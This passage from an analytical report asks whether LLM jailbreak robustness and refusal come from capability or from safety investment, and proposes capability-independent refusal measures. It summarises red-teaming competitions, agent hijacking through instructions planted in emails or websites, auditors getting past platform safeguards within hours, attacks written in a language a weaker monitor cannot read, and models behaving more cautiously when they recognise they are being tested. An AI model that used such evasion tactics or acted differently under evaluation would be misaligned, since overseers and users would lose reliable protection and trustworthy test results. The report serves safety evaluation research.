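This is close to the correlation of 0.34 that *Safety, or Just Capability?* found for jailbreaks in its expanded panel. Such a correlation is weak. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would also be the more robust one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the measures were unrelated.

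The other nine tenths of the variance reflects investment but also differences in policy, errors in measuring robustness, and the limits of GPQA, which Davies calls a flawed measure of capability. The correlation is also imprecise, since with 30 models its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.60.

Greater capability can make a system easier to attack. UK AISI gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't understand. Wei and colleagues described a similar mismatch, but in their case the safety training, rather than the monitoring model, failed to keep up with the model's capabilities.

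The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyze a Gray Swan competition in hijacking AI agents. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and here too the differences did not correlate uniformly with capability.

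In hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a website, and the agent's actual user may have asked for something harmless. The agent has to ignore those instructions, even if the same request would be fine coming from its user. This differs somewhat from getting a model to fulfil a harmful request, so the competition is better evidence about resistance to manipulation than about refusal.

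CAISI also found that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. If a scoreboard reuses old attacks that were mostly developed against weaker models, the more robust models will look safer than they would if someone attacked them directly.

CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan and several leading AI developers worked on the paper that reported these results. The developers can contribute knowledge of their own models, but they have a stake in how the results look.

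### What it costs to break a model

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same attacks on leading models from four developers. They randomly combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of these areas.

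| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert attacks worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, and none worked against GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

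When the same chemical and explosives requests were made without a jailbreak, all the models judged them harmful and did not comply in almost every case. The models could evidently recognize the harm, so better recognition would not have closed the gap. This result also makes company policy a less convincing explanation, because if a company had chosen to let its model answer such questions, the model should have answered them when asked plainly.

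Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks in the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so these differences between developers lasted through a new release. Grok 4.3 had ten expert-designed universal jailbreaks for biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but in the other four areas the newer model had about as many or more. If greater general capability had made Grok more robust, we would expect improvement in all five areas. Improvement in biology alone looks more like a targeted fix.

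*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses. This is a reasonable inference from what the companies have published, but the researchers had no spending figures to compare. The paper also says that every weakness the researchers found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defense exists.

The zeros don't mean that the two strongest models are secure. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The researchers used only static attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests.

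In a check against human labels, the automated grader also missed 23.6 percent of successful jailbreaks, while wrongly counting only 2.3 percent of failures as successes. If it missed the same share for every attack, one that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent (0.90 × 0.764) and would not count as universal. The counts in the table are therefore probably too low, but the models are so far apart that the ranking is unlikely to change.

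FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs the leaderboard, privately sent the developers of the vulnerable models full transcripts of successful attacks, which could help them improve their models before the next test.

### Covert tests by US government auditors

A persistent human attacker can get past safeguards that stop fixed attacks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible information for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two of the attacks involved explosives and two involved the electrical grid.

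The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the auditors got around them with common techniques. The auditors then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but the platforms assembled it within hours, a task that GAO says would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

These tests don't necessarily contradict the zeros for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the auditors needed only one usable plan from each platform, whereas Timm and colleagues required a single attack to work on more than three quarters of the requests in an area. The auditors could also change their approach after each refusal, and they tested earlier versions of the models.

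GAO identifies the platforms only by letter, so its results can't show whether auditors had to work harder against the better-defended companies. Ranking the platforms would mean little anyway, because GAO planned one attack for each and the kinds of attack differed. GAO has no commercial tie to the developers, so its results are a useful check on the other evaluations. They show that none of these companies had reliable protection, even against common techniques.

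### Fifty tries at the same model

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests. In a Gray Swan red-teaming competition in November 2026, attackers succeeded on 0.3 percent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most robust of 24 models, and on 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least robust.

Both figures may sound low, but an attacker can try again. For 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

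1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰ ≈ 14% for GPT-6.1 Terra, and

1 − (1 − 0.114)⁵⁰ ≈ 99.8% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

| Independent attempts | Chance of a break at 0.3% per attempt | Chance of a break at 11.4% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 70% |
| 50 | 14% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 78% | Almost 100% |

An attacker would need about six attempts for an even chance of success against the weaker model and about 231 against the stronger one. The difference matters a lot in practice, especially if the developer suspends suspicious accounts. But even the stronger model would probably fail against someone who could make 500 attempts.

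Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and someone who finds a working attack can reuse it on many requests, so one discovery can lead to a run of successes. Some attackers are also much more skilled than others.

Gray Swan's figures for the competition show that success varied widely among attackers. They list 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 percent, counting each message as an attempt. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 red-teamers achieved a break, so about 74 percent never succeeded. If every message had had a 2.8 percent chance of working, only about 6 percent of people who sent 100 messages would have failed every time. Some of the participants who never succeeded may have sent very few messages, however.

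The table's estimates can therefore be too high or too low. Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds on 3 percent of attempts and the other nine never succeed, which averages to 0.3 percent. A randomly chosen attacker would then have about an 8 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, instead of 14 percent, while the skilled attacker would have a 78 percent chance. A developer worried about serious misuse should care more about the skilled attacker.

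### Large and small models from one company

Gray Swan also tests 54 models for resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The table gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
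| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Astra is OpenAI's flagship and Sol is a cheaper model. Astra did better on both tests, as the scale hypothesis predicts, but the differences are small. The comparison is also a weak test of whether capability matters, because the two product lines are close in capability. On the general capability index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55.

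Google's Gemini 4 Neon was two to four times as easy to break as Astra. It may differ from the OpenAI models in both capability and safeguards, so this gap doesn't favor either explanation.

The security company F5 has scored models with a wider range of capability. Its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) measures resistance to common jailbreaks and hijacking attacks, and a higher score means a more secure model. The table lists models from the top ten in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, along with their average performance on capability tests.

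| Model | Developer | Average performance | Security score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 18.2% | 93.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 38.1% | 89.15 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | Alibaba | 40.2% | 92.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 50.8% | 93.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53.4% | 92.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56.0% | 91.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 57.6% | 92.00 |

GPT-5.4 had less than a third of Claude Opus 5.5's average performance on the capability tests but a slightly higher security score. The security scores of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5.5 and its more capable Opus 5.5 differed by only 0.22 points. GPT-6 Luna performed about twice as well as GPT-5.4 on the capability tests but scored four points lower on security.

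A model doesn't need the highest capability to do well on this test. The table can't show whether capability helps on average, because F5 included only the ten models with the highest security scores, which leaves out both capable and weak models that did badly.

### Similar capability, very different security

The full ranking shows a wider range of security scores than the top ten. By June 2026, F5 Labs (2026) had concluded that capability no longer predicted security and that similarly capable models were at opposite ends of its ranking. In July, F5 Labs reported that the average performance of the latest flagship models clustered between about 38 and 53 percent, but their security scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3.

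GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zai, also scored within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability, but its security score was only 46.58.

Differences this large between similarly capable models are hard to explain by scale. Either investment or policy could explain them, and F5's scores alone don't show which. F5 also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers can't rely on a model's built-in protection. Evidence from several testers is therefore preferable, and Timm and colleagues also found Grok models far easier to break than Claude models.

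Models can differ just as much in over-refusal. *RefusalBench* tests refusal on prompts about biological research. Nine models refused at least 95 percent of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal of harmless ones ranged from 3 percent for Grok 4.20 to 91 percent for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark summarizes the two rates with Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

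A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that perfectly separates the two kinds of request scores 1. Grok 4.20's score is at least 0.92, and Kimi K2.6's is at most 0.09.

Grok was very good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when they were asked plainly, but later Grok models were the easiest to jailbreak in other tests. The tests covered different model versions and subjects, but the results suggest that a company can train a model to judge ordinary requests well without making it resist jailbreaks.

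### Filters that come with the more capable models

The Artificial Analysis safety index, launched in December 2026, covers 56 models and combines four existing public evaluations with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis plots both the overall safety score and the refusal rate against its own measure of intelligence.

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out areas such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Differences in developers' policies therefore matter less, since few developers would want their models to help with these harms.

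But the closed and open models on the chart did not have the same protection. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters those developers use, and runs open models without safety classifiers. Testing open models this way is realistic because an attacker can also run them without classifiers. The difference in protection also means that the most capable models are the most likely to have filters. In October, Artificial Analysis scored the best closed model at 58 and the best open one at 46.

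Suppose every model, open or closed, refuses 80 percent of harmful requests on its own. The closed models also have filters that block half of the harmful requests the models don't refuse, which raises their measured refusal rate to 90 percent. If the closed models are also more capable, refusal will appear to rise with capability even though the models themselves refuse equally often.

Artificial Analysis helps with this problem by separating the model's refusals from those of the developer's service. Even so, the model's count may be too low. If a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests before they reach the model, and the model refuses 35 of the other 40, its count will be 35, though it might have refused 90 or more without the filter. To compare the models themselves, testers would need to send every request to each model with the filters off. For closed models, usually only the developer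 can arrange this.

NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both build AI models, helped develop the list of risks that launched with the index. The other partners include more model developers, Gray Swan, and several companies that sell AI security, so many of those who helped choose the risks have products that the index could help or hurt.

### Why the correlation turned positive

Ren and colleagues found correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance of −28 to −43 percent in 26 chat models, while UK AISI's figure corresponds to a correlation of about +31 percent. Chance could explain some of this difference. Ren and colleagues' correlation for jailbreaks written by people was −31.4 percent. If UK AISI tested 30 models and every model in both samples were independent, sampling error would produce a gap at least as large as the one between −31.4 and +31 percent only about 2 percent of the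 time. If related models halved the effective size of both samples, that probability would be about 13 percent.

A change in which developers made the most capable models is a more interesting explanation. Suppose a model's robustness depends on its capability, c, and on the strength of its safeguards, s:

robustness = α + βc + γs.

A researcher who can't measure safeguards will fit a line to robustness and capability alone. The slope of that line will be

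β + γδ,

where δ is the amount by which safeguards tend to increase with each extra unit of capability in the sample. The fitted slope mixes the effect of capability, β, with the fact that some developers protect their models better than others.

If β = 0, capability has no effect on robustness. With γ = 1, robustness will still appear to fall with capability if the more capable models in a sample have weaker safeguards (δ = −0.3), and to rise if they have stronger ones (δ = 0.3).

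The correlation between capability and refusal may well have changed sign without any change in the effect of capability itself. In Ren and colleagues' sample of older open models, the permissive Mistral models were more capable than the strict Llama 2 models. By 2025, companies with some of the most capable closed models were adding classifiers and training against jailbreaks.

The tests also differed. Ren and colleagues used ready-made jailbreaks to try to get harmful answers from chat models, while UK AISI used attacks from a competition about agents, where a more capable model may be better at noticing that something is wrong. In Zaremba and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning also helped models resist planted instructions, but it didn't help them resist rewritten harmful requests.

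The difference between static and adaptive attacks does not fully explain why some tests give negative results and others positive ones. People adapted their attacks during the competition, but UK AISI measured robustness with a selection of those attacks, many of which may have come from attempts on other models. If attacks from weak targets rarely work on strong ones, as CAISI found, this method could favor models that were already robust and strengthen any measured link between robustness and capability.

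### Spending that outsiders can't see

Developers rarely publish how much they spend on safety, and almost never for a single model. Outsiders usually don't know how many people worked on a model's safeguards, how much computing went into its safety training, or how many attacks the company fixed before release, so they often have to infer the investment from its results.

The argument can be circular when observers infer from a model being hard to break that its developer invested heavily, then cite that investment to explain why it is hard to break. UK AISI's account is less circular because its staff have worked with developers on particular safeguards. But even if they know that a company added a classifier, they may not know what it cost or how much protection the same money would have bought for a smaller model.

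Spending on safety may also rise with capability for ordinary business reasons. A company that can afford the largest training runs can usually afford more red-teaming, and it has more to lose if someone misuses its best model. More capable models can also need more protection, as when Anthropic widened the safety margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers.

Skill could also matter more than money. Two companies might spend the same amount and get very different results because one knew which attacks to train against. Bianchi and colleagues, among others, found that a few hundred well-chosen examples can change refusal a great deal, so budgets would be an imperfect measure of investment even if every developer published them.

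The gap within a single model and the Grok result, where safeguards improved in biology but not elsewhere, are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on guessing how much different companies spent on safeguards. They still can't show how robust a much larger or smaller model would be with the same safeguards.

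## What a measure of refusal independent of capability would need

A measure of refusal is independent of capability if a model does not score better on it merely by being more capable. No single number meets this standard. Testers would need several scores together, because capability can be mistaken for safety in more than one way, and so can strictness.

### Pair harmful requests with harmless ones

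If a test contains only harmful requests, a model can raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, guards against this by pairing safe prompts with unsafe ones that use similar words. A model that reacts only to vocabulary will treat both prompts in a pair alike and get one of them wrong.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated part of this work. A lightly restricted language model wrote harmful prompts and turned each into five that only sounded harmful. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. The resulting benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, plus 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

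Across 32 models, refusal rates on the toxic prompts and on the hard harmless ones had a rank correlation of 0.89. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which includes newer models, reports a similar correlation of 0.836. A developer who advertises a higher refusal rate may therefore only have built a model that refuses more often, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two possibilities. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F is the share of harmless requests refused, then

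d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling the requests apart, and a lower c means that it is more willing to refuse. The table applies these formulas to the full refusals that Röttger and colleagues counted in 2023.

| Model and setting | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
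|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% | 2.88 | −1.14 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14% | 3.04 | −0.44 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.46 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, standard system prompt | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.48 | −0.22 |

Llama 2's system prompt made it much stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The small difference in d′ is well within the margin of error, since one more missed harmful prompt out of 200 would lower the first figure from 2.88 to 2.63. Mistral's safety prompt also mainly made the model stricter, though it seems to have improved discrimination as well.

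Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this more thoroughly, with 13 models and eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of clarity. They measured each factor's influence with partial η², the share of the variation it explains once the other factors are accounted for. The kind of system prompt had a partial η² of 0.08 for d′ and 0.29 for c, while the choice of model had a partial η² of 0.91 for d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual scores are very uncertain.

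Pairing removes the effect of strictness from the comparison, but d′ could still rise with capability. In OR-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B refused 3 percent of the hard harmless prompts, compared with 31 percent for the 8B version. But among the Llama 2 models, the largest refused the most, at 96 percent. Cui and colleagues conclude that larger models don't necessarily balance refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones better.

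### Separate willingness from ability

Suppose a weak model tries to answer a harmful request and produces nonsense. A grader that checks only for refusals will count the answer as dangerous, while one that checks only for useful harmful content will count it as safe. Neither grade records that the model complied but was unable to help.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a test that considers both willingness and ability. It has 313 harmful questions with answers that a grader can check. A language model judges whether each response is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is, with both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

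score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that searched for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT's grader overstated it by 0.01.

The choice of grader can reverse a conclusion. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight classes of attack on three open models. Translation attacks succeeded on 96.0 percent of requests according to a phrase search, but on only 2.7 percent according to a grader that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers read 50 of one model's final responses, and 31 just translated the request back into English.

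StrongREJECT's score is a good measure of how much help an attacker gets, but it has a drawback as a measure of refusal because it multiplies willingness by ability. In this invented example, two very different models get the same average score.

| Invented model | Harmful requests it tries to fulfil | Average quality of those answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and willing | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
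| Capable and reluctant | 20% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the weak model became more capable but no more or less willing, its score could rise to 1.0. It would then seem to have stopped refusing, although it had never refused anything. A measure of refusal independent of capability should therefore report the two middle columns separately.

Souly and colleagues also show how to measure ability by itself. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behavior. Dolphin already answered harmful requests without them, so any change in its score had to come from a change in ability. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal tended to make the answers worse.

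Testers could use harmless questions in the same way to check whether a model understands the form of a request. A model that can't read a request, like GPT-3.5 Turbo with encoded text, has neither refused nor complied, so its response needs a separate category.

### Report how much work an attack took

If a test uses a fixed set of attacks, developers can train against them, and a newer model may then pass without being much harder to attack. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each model, avoid this problem, but their results depend on how hard the attacker tries.

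*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens comparing attack success rates to comparing drug trial results. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. Attack success rates often differ in a similar way, for instance when one study allows a single attempt and another counts the best of many attempts.

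Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity validly. So that others can check this, testers need to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they sampled, and what resources and information the attacker had.

Nguyen and colleagues found that changing these conditions could reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests did 32 percentage points better than one based on fiction. When both attacks could get at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack did 50 points worse. The researchers had also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

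Even requests without a jailbreak need repeated testing. The same researchers sent 50 such harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, and the StrongREJECT-style grader found at least one successful harmful answer for half of the requests. Sending each request only once would have missed many of these failures.

However, more attempts give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects among many responses.

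With a risk-compute curve, testers don't have to choose a single compute budget, but they should still report the number of attempts and the attacker's time. Otherwise, a larger model could look more secure just because it takes more compute to run. The attackers should also be equally capable against every target, or what looks like better refusal could be the result of a weaker attacker.

### Three ways to remove capability from a comparison

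Even good refusal scores don't show why one model refuses better than another. To investigate, researchers can hold the base model fixed, compare several sizes under one training recipe, or adjust the scores statistically for capability.

Holding the base model fixed means giving copies of it different safety training. The copies all start with the same capability, so researchers won't mistake the effect of a larger model for the effect of safety training. They still have to retest capability afterward, because safety training can reduce it. This is the best way to compare training methods, but it can't show the effect of scale.

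Such comparisons can also fall out of use. Ren and colleagues note that early work on robustness to corrupted inputs proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that correlated more closely with it.

To study scale, researchers can give several sizes of the same model family identical safety training. They first have to decide whether "identical" means the same number of examples, the same amount of computing, or the same share of the pretraining budget. In the spam experiments that Canale reanalyzed, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing, so the results could depend on which definition researchers choose.

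Statistical adjustment is the cheapest option because it works on finished models. A researcher fits a line that predicts refusal from capability, then checks how far each model lies above or below it. Suppose that, for a group of older models, the line is

predicted refusal score = 40 + 0.8 × capability score.

A developer's old model scores 50 on capability and 80 on refusal, and its new model scores 60 and 90. The regression predicts 8 points of the 10-point rise in refusal. This does not establish that capability produced 8 points and safety work only 2.

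### When the adjustment misleads

That conclusion could be completely backward. Suppose each point of capability really adds only 0.2 points to the refusal score, while each unit of safety training adds 1 point. Among the older models, developers gave the more capable ones more safety training, about 0.6 extra units for each extra point of capability. A regression that leaves out safety training will then find a slope of

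0.2 + (1 × 0.6) = 0.8,

which is the slope of the line above. Now suppose the new model has 10 more points of capability than the old one and received 8 more units of safety training.

| Source of the 10-point rise | According to the regression | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 8 | 2 |
| Safety training | 2 | 8 |

The regression attributes the effect of the usual amount of safety training to capability. Older models with 10 more points of capability typically had 6 more units of safety training, and this developer provided 8. The leftover 2 points reflect only the 2 units beyond the usual 6. If a developer provided just the usual amount, the leftover would be zero, and the measure would miss the effect of that training.

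The error goes the other way if the most capable older models came from permissive developers.

A researcher could fix the problem by adding safety training to the regression, but outsiders rarely know how much a model received. Even with perfect data, the two effects would be hard to separate if capability and safety training usually rose together. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, the standard error of each estimated effect would be

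1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3

times as large as if they were unrelated. A researcher would need about five times as many models to get the same precision.

### Cross size with safety training

A factorial experiment solves this problem by testing every combination of model size and safety training. This invented example shows the share of harmful requests that each of four models refuses.

| | Little safety training | Full safety training |
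|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 70% |
| Large model | 24% | 88% |

The larger model refuses only 4 points more than the smaller one with little safety training, but 18 points more with full safety training. The 14-point difference between these gaps is called the interaction. In this example, scale alone raises refusal only slightly, but it makes safety training more effective.

A comparison of ordinary releases may include only the small model with little safety training and the large one with full safety training. Refusal rises from 20 to 88 percent between them, but no one can tell from those two numbers how much of the rise came from size, training or their interaction.

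A real experiment would need to measure over-refusal, answer quality and resistance to attack across the same grid. It would also need more than two model sizes and several training runs for each combination, since a single run could do unusually well or badly by chance.

Pretraining is the most expensive part of the experiment, but researchers can reuse each base model for every level of safety training. Testing three model sizes at three levels each would take three pretraining runs and nine rounds of safety training, not counting repeats. Researchers could skip pretraining by using an open model family, though they would have to check whether the pretraining data already contained refusals by other assistants. Only the developers of the largest models could test whether the results hold at that scale.

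### What refusal tests can learn from calibration

The Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, shows how to take a mixed score apart. It measures the squared gap between a model's predicted probabilities and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two terms:

E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c) × (1 − a(c))].

Here c is the model's confidence in an answer, a(c) is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, and E means the average. The left term is the calibration error. The right term shrinks as the model becomes highly accurate, even if its calibration doesn't improve.

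Consider two invented models, each of which always states the same confidence.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Accuracy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The overconfident model gets the better total, even though only the other model's confidence matches its accuracy. The calibration term alone ranks them correctly. The same thing happens in image recognition, where Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 98.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the calibration term had only a 15.2 percent correlation.

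A harmfulness score can be split in much the same way, into the share of harmful requests a model tries to fulfil, which measures refusal, and the quality of its answers. Combining the two tends to hide progress, since a more capable model gives better harmful answers when it complies, whereas combining the parts of the Brier score makes progress look larger than it is.

A model needs some ability to recognize a disguised harmful request, so its willingness to comply may still depend on capability even when the two are measured separately. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, so designers of a refusal measure would still have to check how closely it does.

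### Zero correlation is not the goal

Some safety properties may really improve with capability, and they are still worth measuring. If a more capable model recognizes more of the disguised requests for help with crimes, potential victims are safer, even if the developer did no extra safety work. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release needs to know how well protected the model is, including any protection that came from capability.

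Aiming for zero correlation with capability could also make a test worse. A designer could achieve this by deleting every item on which capable models do better, which would probably remove many of the disguised requests. The remaining test would be less open to safetywashing but would miss an important part of refusal.

Ren and colleagues suggest judging new safety techniques partly by whether they make safety improve with scale. A technique that did this would raise the correlation between refusal and capability, as full safety training does in the factorial example, so they don't treat zero correlation as the goal either.

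The objection is a good reason to keep publishing ordinary refusal scores. But a company needs evidence that its model refuses better than an equally capable one without the extra safety work before it credits that work for an increase.

### Common faults in safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 existing benchmarks and found that many fall short of more basic standards.

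| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of test data | 89% |
| Cover only known risks with predefined tests | 81% |
| Rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates | 79% |
| Test only a single question and answer | 68% |
| Base their definitions on an established framework or standard | 38% |
| State which risks they leave out | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 17% |

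One researcher classified the benchmarks and another checked the results, and they describe the exact counts as indicative. Fixed data and single questions are especially worrying for refusal, because real attackers adapt and can keep a conversation going.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. They advise benchmark designers to look for unfamiliar risks and to say what their tests leave out. They also call for justified severity scales, estimates of uncertainty, and failure rates that reflect how often each kind of request occurs. The remaining recommendations concern whether a score means anything outside the test. These include defining each harm, recording the exact model version and settings, using realistic conversations, and revising the test with the people the harms affect.

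Their correction for how often requests occur is simple:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6 percent of test requests for sexual content and 84.8 percent of those involving violence or extremism. Sexual content was far more common in a public collection of chatbot conversations, so its estimated exposure was much higher, at about 11.5 per 1,000 requests compared with 1.2 for violence or extremism. The collection may not represent all users, and frequency doesn't measure severity. Requests for help with a biological weapon are extremely rare, but one useful answer could matter more than thousands of milder failures.

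These recommendations would make refusal tests more informative, but none includes controlling for capability. The review mentions that safety scores may mainly reflect capability, but a benchmark could follow all ten recommendations and still be open to safetywashing.

### Tests that models have seen or can recognize

Public test items can end up in training data, so a model may refuse harmful test prompts because it has learned those particular prompts. A larger model may remember more of them. Public tests also become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models had near-perfect scores on the classic over-refusal tests.

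Private test items prevent developers from training on them, but it matters who holds them. Cui and colleagues note that developers of models such as Llama 3 replaced XSTest with their own private datasets. Outsiders can't check whether a company's private prompts are difficult, or whether the company chose them to suit its model. An independent tester could keep current items secret and publish old ones after replacing them.

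Another option is to generate new items for every test. When *SSP-Bench* compared fixed tests with newly generated ones, most models changed rank, by 2.65 places on average and by as many as seven. The ranks may have changed because some models had trained on the fixed tests, but the new items may also have measured something slightly different. Newly generated tests need a shared set of calibration items, so that a change in difficulty doesn't look like a change in refusal.

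A model may also recognize that it is being tested and refuse more than it would in ordinary use. More capable models are probably better at noticing this, so capability could raise the score without making users safer.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this by telling models in a system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the instruction applied only to one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. They then used item response theory to look for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing difficult ones. They caught at least 80 percent of these selective changes, using a threshold that would also flag 10 percent of honest models.

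The method is useful for screening but not for proof. If 5 out of 100 models changed their behavior under test, it would catch about 4 and wrongly flag 9 or 10 others. It also needs earlier results from the same model to detect caution that is equal across all items. The models in this experiment were following an explicit instruction, and a model that recognized tests on its own might leave fewer traces.

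Testers could also place the same requests in an obvious test and in realistic conversations, then compare the refusal rates. A much higher rate in the test would suggest that the test score overstates refusal in ordinary use.

### What developers would have to disclose

Independent testers can meet many of these requirements, but they can't reconstruct how a company trained its model. Four kinds of information would help most.

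| Disclosure | Error it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Results for the base model and after each stage of post-training | Crediting scale with the effect of safety training, or missing a stage that weakened refusal |
| Results on the same requests with and without filters | Mistaking a better filter for a better model |
| The rules that the model was trained to follow | Counting a deliberate policy as a failure of training |
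| Resources spent on safety | Mistaking heavier investment for an effect of capability |

Results should include refusal, over-refusal and capability at each stage of training. Scores for the finished Tulu 3 model alone would not have shown how much resistance to jailbreaks it lost after supervised fine-tuning.

The same requests have to be tested with and without filters, because a filter can hide whether the model itself would have refused. Yu and colleagues likewise ask benchmark designers to state whether they tested the model alone or the whole system.

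Spending is the hardest item to define. A single sum of money would show little about how well a developer spent it. Developers could instead report the number and kind of safety examples, the compute used for safety training, the hours of red-teaming, and the number of attacks they fixed before release. They may not want competitors to see these figures, but they could give them to an independent auditor.

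A company could also safetywash a spending figure by counting ordinary post-training as safety work. Auditors would need one definition of safety work for all developers and enough access to check which training data and staff time went into refusal.
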